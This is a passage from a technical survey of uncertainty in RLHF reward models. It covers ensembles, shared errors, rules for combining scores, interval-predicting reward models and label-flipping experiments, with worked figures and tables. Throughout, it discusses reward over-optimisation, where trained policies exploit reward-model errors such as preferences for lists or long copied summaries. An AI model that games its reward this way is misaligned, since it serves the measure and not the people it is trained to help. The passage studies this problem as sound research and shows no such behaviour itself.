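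Combining five reward models improved the results. When a single large reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its picks beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model trained on the same data. An ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its five models had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90.0% when they had different pretraining seeds. The advantage was clearer under hard optimisation with the smallest reward models. For assistant replies, lowering the KL coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.025 changed the larger reward model's average score as follows:

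| Reward used for training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three policies over-optimised, but the third lost much less than the others.

### Errors that every member makes

The variance common to all 25 reward models includes differences in quality and errors that every model makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors by comparing the trained policies' answers with the preference data. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies in the data were lists. The share rose to roughly 50% in policies trained against three of the five ensemble members and against the ensemble itself. Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy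 instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensemble's spread did not reveal any of these errors, because its members all gave high scores to the same features.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this limit with a simple formula. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error c that all of them share and an independent error u of its own. Then

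variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their mean. For example, five models with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.08, while the error in their mean score has a variance of 1.02. If they instead had no shared error and an individual variance of 1, the disagreement would be ten times as large, 0.8, but the variance of the error would be only 0.2. An ensemble with a small spread can be much less accurate than one with a large spread.

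As with raters, comparing the members with one another can't reveal an error that they all share, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality, such as new human judgements. But the developer can't distinguish random error in that measure from an error that all the reward models share. If the shared error has a variance of 0.5 and the outside measure has an error variance of 0.3, the developer will estimate the shared error's variance as 0.8. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, calculating the reward models' errors against each, and taking the covariance between the two sets. On average, the measures' errors then add nothing to the estimate. Two groups of raters from the same supplier would be a poor choice, since they probably share some tastes.

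Models from different developers can have weaknesses in common. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on mathematics problems with a reward averaged over language models from four families: Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward continued to rise. The experiment is not a direct test of reward-model ensembles, because the evaluators were general language models rather than reward models fitted to labels, and one of them was the policy itself. When the members of an ensemble do share weaknesses, adding more members only brings the policy closer to one trained on their shared bias, as the theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies.

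### Does a larger spread mean a larger error?

Gleave and Irving ran one of the few direct tests of whether a reward model's error is larger where an ensemble's spread is larger. They fitted one reward model to a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and used it as an artificial rater, so they knew the exact probability of each label. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and compared each ensemble's variance on a pair with the error of its prediction. The rank correlation was only 0.25 for ensembles of three and 0.36 for ensembles of 42, so even with 42 models the spread explained just 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the pairs improved the correlation slightly, but not significantly.

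The same ensembles were well calibrated overall. When they predicted that raters would prefer a summary 70% of the time, raters did so about 70% of the time. But they were poor at distinguishing pairs that naturally split raters almost evenly from pairs on which the reward model lacked evidence. This also made them less useful for choosing which comparisons to label. When Gleave and Irving used the ensembles to select 4,096 comparisons for people to label, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results for different pretraining seeds support this explanation, although their study measured the policies' answers rather than the correlation between spread and error.

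Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to label responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. The members of each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. To imitate human inconsistency, they also trained ensembles with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

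Best-of-n with an ensemble ended with about 30% higher true reward than best-of-n with a single reward model when the labels were correct, and up to 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but more cautious ways of combining them did not, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. In PPO training, the cautious combinations prevented over-optimisation with a KL coefficient of only 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which also reduced the final reward. Ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong.

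Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that their findings differ from those of Coste and colleagues partly because of human labels. In the experiments with an artificial rater, the rater's preferences are correct by definition, and labels are flipped without regard to the answers' content. A preference for long answers that all human raters share therefore cannot appear as an error in these experiments.

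The variance between ensemble members started much higher with 25% label noise than with correct labels. Every member learned from the same wrong labels, so the noise affected the variance indirectly. This may have happened because training passed through the data five times, which would let each member fit the wrong labels differently. A spread of this kind may indicate that labels are noisy, but it does not necessarily equal the variation between reward models trained on fresh sets of labels.

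The variance also rose during policy training. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on the mean score, as the policy found answers that some ensemble members overrated. It grew by only about 20% when training penalized the variance.

### Cheaper ensembles and larger models

Training several complete reward models takes a lot of computation, so most later designs share one pretrained model. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises several of these designs. Some give a shared network several final layers, while others use adapters, and one comparison found that adapters protected better against over-optimisation. Another method averages the weights of several reward models into a single model, which saves computation when scoring answers but leaves no spread to measure. Models that share nearly the whole network can still differ. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*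 (2025) reports that final layers trained identically on the same data disagree about the gap between two answers' scores as well as about each score.

*RewardUQ* compares four of the cheaper methods on equal terms:

- 20 small heads on a fixed language model
- 8 adapters, each with its own final layer
- dropout in a policy trained with DPO, with 20 random patterns of switched-off connections
- a Bayesian linear head, which is the Laplace approximation for a linear reward

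The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known preferences. They started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. Adapters and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers used models with at most 4 billion parameters for these methods.

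Each method gives every answer an interval, and the researchers called a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals didn't overlap. Their main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the small heads beat it on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, particularly for the two methods that keep the language model's features fixed. Both improved considerably when they started from a Skywork model. Increasing model size helped less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

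The Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Errors in those labels affect the features that every head or adapter shares, so they add little or nothing to the ensemble's spread. Starting from a good reward model makes predictions more accurate, but it also means the ensemble can't measure the uncertainty that comes from most of the labels.

All four methods seemed reasonably well calibrated. In the two models the researchers examined most closely, the predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. However, the bounds count as wrong only when the observed frequency lies outside them, so extremely wide bounds would have zero error. The width of the bounds was also largely the researchers' choice. They used two standard deviations for the small heads and dropout, but half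 a standard deviation for the Bayesian head.

To save computation, they also left the factor p(1 − p) out of the curvature H for the Bayesian head. That factor is never more than 0.25, so leaving it out makes the standard uncertainty at most half the value from the full formula, ignoring the prior. In the medical example, it would be 0.050 instead of 0.100. These simplifications matter little for ranking pairs from more to less certain, but an uncertainty budget needs the correct size of each uncertainty. The researchers deliberately did not test policies trained with these reward models, so the comparison doesn't show which method predicts how much a policy would vary.

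The spread may also shrink as models get bigger, for reasons unrelated to the data. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. If the predictions of independently trained trees have variance v, the predictions of forests with k trees have variance v/k, so two large forests agree closely even if both were trained on very little data. Large neural networks may average over many internal solutions in a similar way. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, the fine-tuning seed instead mattered more as size increased, but their largest models were small by current standards.

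### Combining the scores

A developer who trains a policy on an ensemble has to combine several scores into one. Coste and colleagues compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose four reward models give an answer 3 points and a fifth gives it −2, while all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.0, but the second has the higher minimum. The third rule, with λ at 0.5, also favours the second answer, because the first answer's sample variance of 5 reduces its score to −0.5.

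Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules come from one formula. They imagine an opponent who can give more weight to the members with low scores, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The opponent's best choice is to weight each score r in proportion to exp(−r/β). Adding the resulting average and the payment gives the cautious score

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)).

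If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them nearly unchanged, and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution with variance s², the result is exactly the mean minus s²/(2β). The table shows both versions for the answer with four scores of 3 and one of −2.

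| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −10.5 |

The two versions agree when β is large. When β is 0.2, the version for normal distributions gives the answer a score far below −2, although no ensemble member scored it that low.

The β in this formula sets how far the opponent can go, and it can differ from the KL coefficient used in policy training. Hahami and colleagues use one value for both to avoid an extra setting. Their rule then gives λ = 1/(2β), which is 50 when β is 0.01. Coste and colleagues got good results with the same β and a λ of 0.5, which is a hundred times smaller. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

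The variance is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. If scores are normally distributed, the estimate from five members has a relative error of about 71%, twice that of the standard deviation, and in 95% of cases it would lie between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 200 members. Training would also favor answers whose variance the ensemble underestimates, because their penalty is too small.

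The choice of rule for combining the members' scores often makes little difference. For best-of-64 summaries chosen by ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds, Eisenstein and colleagues found win rates of 90.0% for the mean, 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% for the median and 88.3% for the minimum. Coste and colleagues found larger differences when labels were noisy and optimisation was hard. Their ensembles of four and five members performed similarly in most cases, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Four or five members may be enough to improve a policy, but they are too few to measure its uncertainty well.

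A penalty on disagreement can also change the behaviour the developer wants to measure. In an earlier example, training on one reward model lowered the refusal rate from 50% to 27%, only because the model's errors were larger on full answers than on refusals. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would make it 45%, close to the correct 50%. Also subtracting the members' variance divided by 2β would raise it to 69%, even if the developer knew the variances exactly. This penalty is too large because averaging already reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single member's. Since the reward models agree more about refusals in this example, penalising disagreement makes the assistant refuse more often.

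### Reward models that give a range

A developer can train one reward model that outputs a range of scores instead of training several models. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, called PURM, in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. It gives each answer a mean score and a standard deviation. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the scores the two answers might have. If A's mean is 2 higher than B's, this probability is 88% when the scores are certain, but about 78% when the gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.

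A fixed gap of 1.25 would also give 78%, so labels for one pair can't distinguish a large, uncertain gap from a small, certain one. Only comparisons with other answers can help separate them. The predicted standard deviation describes variation in the labels, such as disagreement and label noise, so if raters' choices really varied in this way, it would not shrink to zero even with unlimited labels. An ensemble's spread, by contrast, would usually shrink as the labels determined the reward more precisely.

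Sun and colleagues tested PURM by reversing different shares of the training labels. Its uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed and then fell. This is the correct pattern, because a dataset with every label reversed is as consistent as one with none reversed. The spread of a five-member ensemble did not follow this pattern. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' finding that label noise increases an ensemble's variance, but Sun and colleagues used much larger reward models, and noise can also reduce an ensemble's spread by shrinking all the score gaps.

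The comparison also favours PURM because of how the researchers defined its uncertainty. They measured how much an answer's distribution of scores overlaps with those of other answers, rather than using the predicted standard deviation directly. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for widely separated ones. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart have an overlap of 0.61. If noisy labels halve the distance between the means, the overlap rises to 0.88, even if neither standard deviation changes. Noisy labels shrink score gaps in any Bradley-Terry model, so part of PURM's apparent advantage may come from the overlap measure.

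PURM's uncertainty was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text than for ordinary chat, while the ensemble's was about the same for all four. This suggests that the predicted range can sometimes indicate unfamiliar answers as well as noisy labels. But the range comes from one training run, and its values could change with a new seed or new raters. Repeated runs would be needed to measure that variation for a budget.

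Conformal prediction instead uses held-out data to decide how wide a range should be. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the reward for each answer, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of rewards should fall below. For each held-out answer with a known reward, they counted how many neighbouring intervals between quantiles they had to join to include that reward, starting with the shortest possible block. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90%, they would use the 900th smallest count for all new answers. The range is therefore wider where the predicted quantiles are farther apart.

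If new answers are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the range contains the reward at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor reward model, though its ranges may be very wide. The guarantee is an average over answers, so if one answer in ten is rare, the range could contain the reward for 95% of common answers and only 45% of rare ones. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for almost every individual answer as the held-out set grows, provided the predicted quantiles become correct.

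Policy training breaks the assumption of exchangeability because it favours unusual answers with high scores. The researchers still found the width of an answer's range useful for training with GRPO. In their illustration, a long, repetitive answer receives a mistaken score of 20 and a good, brief answer receives 8. The mistake raises the group's average to 9, so ordinary GRPO makes the good answer less likely. Their method gives less weight to answers with wide ranges, which limits the effect of such mistakes.

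A conformal range covers individual rewards, but the budget requires the uncertainty of the fitted reward. Suppose raters' scores for one answer are normally distributed around 50, with a standard deviation of 25. A range that contains 90% of their scores runs from about 9 to 91, but the average of 2,500 raters has a standard uncertainty of only 0.5. Hiring a million raters would not narrow the range. If the held-out labels come from the same raters as the training labels, the 90% guarantee applies only to people like them, and the scores of users with other tastes may fall outside the range much more often.

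## How much label uncertainty shows up in trained policies?

Users never see a reward model's scores, so uncertainty in those scores matters only if it changes the policy. Researchers have looked for such changes by deliberately corrupting labels, training policies against different reward models, and repeating policy training with the same reward. The results can help fill in the uncertainty budget, but some belong in a different row than their papers suggest.

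### Flipping labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. A policy with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of answers, and a reward model with 11 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers treated these choices as the correct labels. They then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, trained the policy with DPO, and measured how often its answers beat those of the starting policy. They repeated each condition 5 to 10 times with different seeds.

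When less than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the trained policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still won more than half of its comparisons when 45% of labels were wrong, and training made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

Later experiments used newer models and real preference datasets. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic's public HH dataset or UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the helpfulness part of HH and a dataset of Reddit summaries. The table shows the win rates of policies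 trained with ordinary DPO.

| Study and policy | Dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HH | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% |
| Same policy | UltraFeedback | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Same policy | Reddit summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
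| Same policy | Reddit summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

On HH, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the Llama policy's win rate by 4.9 points in the first study and 15.6 in the second. The difference may be partly because the two studies used different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared each trained policy with the model it started from, so a 50% win rate means DPO made no improvement. Measured from 50%, the flips removed 44% of the Llama policy's lead over its starting model and 68% of Qwen's.

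Nishimori and colleagues compared the policy's answers with a reference answer for each prompt, but their tables don't include the policy's win rate before DPO. A model already tuned to follow instructions might have beaten many of the reference answers without preference training. If it had started at 75%, for example, the flipped labels would have removed about half of DPO's gain. The 4.9-point drop therefore doesn't show that label noise has little effect.

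The study also reports standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points over ten seeds on HH. The seeds affected only the test answers each finished policy generated. With 1,024 test prompts, chance differences between independent verdicts would produce a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.3 points, so evaluation alone can explain the variation. The reported deviations therefore belong in the uncertainty budget's row for test prompts and sampled answers. They don't measure how much the win rate would change if the researchers trained the policy again. Wang and colleagues report no standard deviations for their win rates.

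Both studies began with imperfect labels. If 20% of the original labels were wrong, flipping a random 40% of all labels would raise the share of wrong labels to 44% rather than 60%, because some flips would correct mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were "noisy", meaning they disagreed with a standard such as expert judgement.

### Why the first flips do little damage

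Random flips shrink the gaps between rewards but, with enough data, leave the answers in the same order. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the ideal policy to improve on its starting point. This follows from the covariance identity for trained policies, because the weights exp(r/β) rise with the true reward whenever r orders the answers correctly. The improvement may still be too large or too small.

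Large datasets can also make up for many random mistakes. If a developer randomly flips a share e of the labels, the average signal in each label shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original strength. When preferences are fairly evenly split, flipping hardly changes the randomness of each label. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of labels, so n partly flipped labels are worth about (1 − 2e)²n unflipped ones. The last column below uses Aouad and colleagues' proposed rule that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of log M for M comparisons.

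| Labels flipped | Signal left in each label | 20,000 labels are worth | Predicted gain compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20,000 | 100% |
| 20% | 60% | 7,200 | 95% |
| 30% | 40% | 3,200 | 90% |
| 40% | 20% | 800 | 82% |
| 45% | 10% | 200 | 73% |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | None |

This calculation reproduces the slow initial decline and the collapse near 50%. But in the second study, DPO lost much more than 18% of its lead with 40% of labels flipped. Although a lead in win rate is not the same as a gain in reward, the extra loss is large enough to suggest that the policies learned some of the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

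Training for many passes through the data makes a model more likely to memorise mistaken labels. Nishimori and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise which of two handwritten digits was larger. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% when they flipped 40% of 10,000 labels. The network was trained for 100 passes through its data, while the language model in the same paper was trained on each pair once. The tasks differ in other ways, but the repeated passes would have given the network far more opportunity to memorise mistakes.

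A loss function that expects flips can recover some of the lost performance. Wang and colleagues put the flip formula into the ordinary loss. Leaving out a constant, theirs is

loss = −log[η + (1 − 2η) · σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)],

where η is an assumed flip rate. Suppose the reward model scores the rejected answer 5 points higher than the preferred one. The ordinary loss pulls on this gap with a strength of 0.99, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With η at 20%, the new loss pulls with a strength of only 0.02, because the label is more likely to be a mistake than a rare preference.

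With 40% of the labels flipped, the DPO version of this loss raised the win rate on HH from 69.8% to 85.6% for the Llama policy and from 58.2% to 73.0% for Qwen. So the labels still contained much of the information that ordinary DPO had failed to use. The new loss also improved the win rate when no flips were added, from 85.4% to 90.8% for Llama.

The two studies got different results with rDPO, an older correction that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels. With 40% flips, it raised the Llama policy's win rate on HH from 69.8% to 84.4% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but only from 79.6% to 79.7% in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, even though they supplied the exact flip rate. A sign error may explain the difference. The formula in Nishimori and colleagues' appendix adds a term that rDPO should subtract, which turns it into a rescaled form of label smoothing, a method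 that trains on a mixture of each label and its opposite. Their results for rDPO and label smoothing were within 1.4 points of each other in every condition. However, their code may differ from the printed formula.

### Errors that do more damage than random flips

Real raters' mistakes can follow a pattern, and a pattern can change the order of the rewards. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β is 0.2, the ideal policy chooses A 98.6% of the time. Now change one label in five:

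- If the changes are random flips, A wins 62% of comparisons and the policy still chooses A 92% of the time.
- If every change turns a vote for A into a vote for B, each answer wins half of the comparisons and the policy chooses A only 50% of the time.

Nishimori and colleagues describe a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs, this rater is wrong 20% of the time, the same error rate as correct labels with 20% flipped at random. They prove that such one-sided errors are equivalent to random flips at the average rate, but they assume that errors don't depend on the content of the answers. A reward model that can detect GPT-4's style will learn to reward it. No loss function can recover the true preferences from this rater's labels, because the labels don't show which pairs GPT-4 did worse in.

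The proof covers a rater who favours whichever answer appears first, as long as the answers are shown in random order. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real noise varies from pair to pair, since people are more likely to make mistakes when two answers are similar.

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested noise that varied in this way. Besides random flips, they tried labels that were less reliable for similar answers, and labels from a reward model with a random error added to each score. All three kinds did similar harm at the same overall rate, so they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three favoured a particular style or length of answer, so the experiments don't cover biases such as a shared preference for longer answers.

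Some types of noise were easier to remove than others. Keeping only pairs whose better answer had at least an 80% chance of winning discarded more than half the data, but improved the policy for the two types of noise that most affected pairs of similar answers. This filtering didn't help with random flips, which were just as common among clear-cut pairs. The researchers calculated these chances with the same reward model that defined which answer was truly better, which real developers don't have. A stronger KL penalty generally didn't reduce the damage, and more dropout made performance worse.

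Flipping labels independently also leaves out the effect of which raters are chosen. Suppose 60% of people consistently prefer A and 40% consistently prefer B. A developer who hires 20 people at random has a 13% chance of getting a majority who prefer B, and a reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels from each of them would then favor B. If everyone preferred A but 40% of 20,000 labels were random mistakes, the chance of the model favoring B would be practically zero. The average share of votes for B is 40% in both cases, but the label-flipping experiments reproduce only the case of random mistakes.

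Correcting for flipped labels can remove real disagreement. Wang and colleagues assume that everyone would agree on every pair if nobody made a mistake. When the assumed flip rate η is 40%, their loss treats a 60–40 split as a unanimous preference obscured by errors, so it pushes the reward gap to grow without limit. Setting η too high does no harm if their assumption holds, but where people do disagree, it would teach the policy to ignore a large minority.

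### Eighty policies trained on one reward

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained ten reward models that share a frozen language model and differ only in their final layer. It then used the mean of their scores to train 80 GPT-2 policies with PPO. It trained another 80 with a variance-aware penalty, which discourages changes to an answer's probability more strongly when the ten reward models disagree about that answer. A larger public reward model served as the measure of the answers' true quality.

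| Result over 80 policies | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation between policies | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Share that ended below the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The averages did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the benefit came from the smaller spread. If the policies' rewards were normally distributed and the starting policy scored about 0.16, these averages and standard deviations would give almost exactly 29% and 5%. Ordinary training would then have raised the reward by 0.15 on average, with a standard deviation between runs almost twice that gain.

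However, none of this spread came from differences between reward models. According to the paper's algorithm, every run used the mean of the same ten layers, so all 80 policies received the same score for the same answer. The policies differed because of chance during training, and their measured rewards also varied with the answers sampled at evaluation. The standard deviation of 0.28 therefore belongs in the budget's rows for policy training and evaluation. It may not apply to larger models or longer answers, since the experiment used GPT-2, a small model, with answers of at most 32 new tokens (words or pieces of words).

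The paper's six other conditions used rewards from language models to train Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B. For each text, a language model estimated the range of ratings people might give for aesthetic value on a scale from 1 to 100. The reward was a random number from this range, and the midpoint was treated as the true reward. Ordinary PPO left 18% to 48% of policies worse than the starting policy, compared with 6% to 41% for the variance-aware version.

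These conditions added fresh noise to the reward each time an answer was scored, and such noise largely averages out during training. If its standard deviation is 10 points, the average error over 1,000 scorings is typically about 0.3 points. An error in a fitted reward model, however, stays the same and keeps pushing the policy in one direction. The ranges were also a language model's guesses about people, not measurements of how much they disagreed. The learning rate listed for Qwen is about 4,500 times smaller than the one for GPT-2, so unless this is a misprint, the Qwen policies probably changed very little.

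The theory behind the penalty assumes that the errors in different answers' scores are independent, but answers with similar features usually share errors. Under one theorem, a penalised estimate stays below the best achievable true gain with probability at least 1 − exp(−N/λ²), where N is the number of prompt–answer pairs and λ is the strength of the penalty. The exponent appears to be inverted, because as written a stronger penalty would weaken the guarantee, and the paper's proof leads to 1 − exp(−λ²/N). With the corrected exponent, 95% confidence for only 1,000 pairs requires a λ of about 55, so the guarantee has little practical use for a language model.

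### A different reward for each policy

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the same researchers, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, varied the reward itself. They fitted 20 final layers to about 9,700 human comparisons. Unlike the earlier ten, these layers shared a language model that also changed during training. The researchers then trained a set of policies on each layer's reward alone, using the same PPO seed throughout. They judged the policies with a separate reward model and recorded how often they ended no better than the starting policy.

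The study compared ordinary PPO with risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), which subtracts an average from each score and divides the result by the variance of the other 19 layers' scores. Answers on which the layers disagree therefore have less influence. The table shows the share of policies that failed to improve, at increasing limits on the KL divergence from the starting policy.

| Policy and method | KL up to 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
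|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, ordinary PPO | 16% | 16% | 20% | 27% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 15% | 16% | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary PPO | 28% | 36% | 47% | 55% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

In the medical example with two replies, a policy gets worse exactly when the estimated reward gap has the wrong sign. If the true gap is 0.080 and its standard uncertainty is 0.100, this happens 21% of the time, whatever the value of β. Banerjee and colleagues generalise this calculation to many answers, and allow their errors to be correlated. For small changes to the policy, the chance of ending up no better is

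Φ(−z),

where z is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation over repeated reward models, both measured along a fixed direction of change. Φ converts this into a probability from the normal distribution. Since z is positive, the chance is always below 50%.

Ordinary PPO reached 55% and 64% with Qwen, so random differences between reward models cannot fully explain the results. The policies had moved too far for the small-change formula to apply. The layers probably also shared errors, since they had the same labels and underlying language model, and on average each predicted only 58.6% of held-out preferences correctly. The table therefore shows the combined effect of reward-model variance, shared error and over-optimisation.

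The percentages are also imprecise. The paper gives the number of Qwen comparisons at each KL limit as about 20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another. A second experiment changed the number of layers used to estimate the variance. Ordinary PPO doesn't use this estimate, yet its failure rate at the tightest KL limit rose from 28% with 20 layers to 43% with 10 and 48% with 5. This may be because smaller ensembles provided fewer, different rewards to train on. RAPO's failure rate stayed well below ordinary PPO's in every case, but the exact rates seem to depend heavily on the chosen layers.

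RAPO uses the variance of raw scores, which may partly measure harmless disagreement about an arbitrary constant added to both answers' scores. In the researchers' earlier ten-layer ensemble, the variance of a single answer's score on reasoning questions averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between two answers' scores was only 0.09. Independent errors would have made the variance of the gap about twice that of a single score. Nearly all the disagreement was therefore in the constant, which cancels when the scores are subtracted.

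In simulations with known errors, the theoretically best version of such a method lowered the chance of getting worse from 16–19% to 5–7% when the largest error variance was up to 50 times the smallest, but it did not help when all variances were equal. In a related simulation, estimating the variances from only three reward models gave a failure rate of 5.2%, while ignoring them gave 3.4%. Five models were enough for the method to help. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, as Coste and colleagues did with separately trained reward models, made almost no difference in the experiments with Pythia and Qwen.

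### Why accuracy is a poor guide to the policy

The accuracy of the 20 reward layers didn't depend on which policy learned from them, yet ordinary PPO failed more often with Qwen than with Pythia. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them or how it scores the answers a particular policy writes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training improves a policy very slowly if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the policy's own answers, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A less accurate reward model whose scores are more spread out can produce a better policy in the same time. The spread depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work poorly for another.

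The covariance formula gives an intuition for this result, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so a small spread in the scores limits every change in behaviour. Suppose two reward models rank a pair of answers in the same order, but the scores differ by 0.01 in one and by 1 in the other. With β at 0.2, the first multiplies the odds of the better answer by 1.05 and the second by 148.

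Razin and colleagues call this spread "reward variance". It is how much one reward model's scores differ among a policy's answers, whereas reward-model variance is how much the score of one answer changes when a developer refits the reward model. A reward model can have a large spread and still be almost identical after refitting, if the labels are clear and plentiful. It can also have a small spread and a large reward-model variance, in which case a small change in the labels could reverse the order of its scores.

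Random label flips shrink the gaps between fitted rewards. If 80% of raters prefer an answer, flipping 40% of the labels reduces that answer's share of wins to 56% and the fitted reward gap from 1.39 to 0.24. With β unchanged, the ideal policy then moves much less. This smaller shift may explain some of the performance lost in the flipping experiments, and a smaller β could offset it if the order of the rewards is still correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so it would compensate for the smaller gaps automatically but also magnify the random errors in them.

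### What no experiment has varied

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler | Label noise and experiment seeds | Source of the true labels | Win rate against the starting policy |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Random flips and seeds for test answers | Raters behind the original labels | Win rate against reference answers |
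| Wang and colleagues | Random flips | Raters behind the original labels | Win rate against the starting policy |
| *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, GPT-2 | Chance in policy training and evaluation | Labels and reward ensemble | Average true reward |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Final layer of the reward model | Labels, shared language model and PPO seed | Share of policies that failed to improve |

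None of these experiments replaced the raters, and all measured overall quality rather than a particular behaviour. An average can hide changes that matter to users. If an assistant's refusal rate rose from 8% to 12%, and every additional refusal turned a win into a loss, its win rate would fall by only 4 points. That is a smaller fall than Nishimori and colleagues found on HH with 40% flips, but 50% more users would have their questions refused.

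None of them trained policies with several seeds on each of several reward models, either. The GPT-2 experiment varied the training with one reward, while the later experiment varied the reward with one PPO seed. Their policies, reward models and measures of quality differ too much for a comparison to show which source of variation is larger. Varying both in one experiment would be feasible at this scale. Banerjee and colleagues report that a training run took about an hour, so repeating ordinary PPO at one KL setting with two more seeds for each of the 20 rewards would take about 40 hours of computation.

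## Which method covers which part of the budget?

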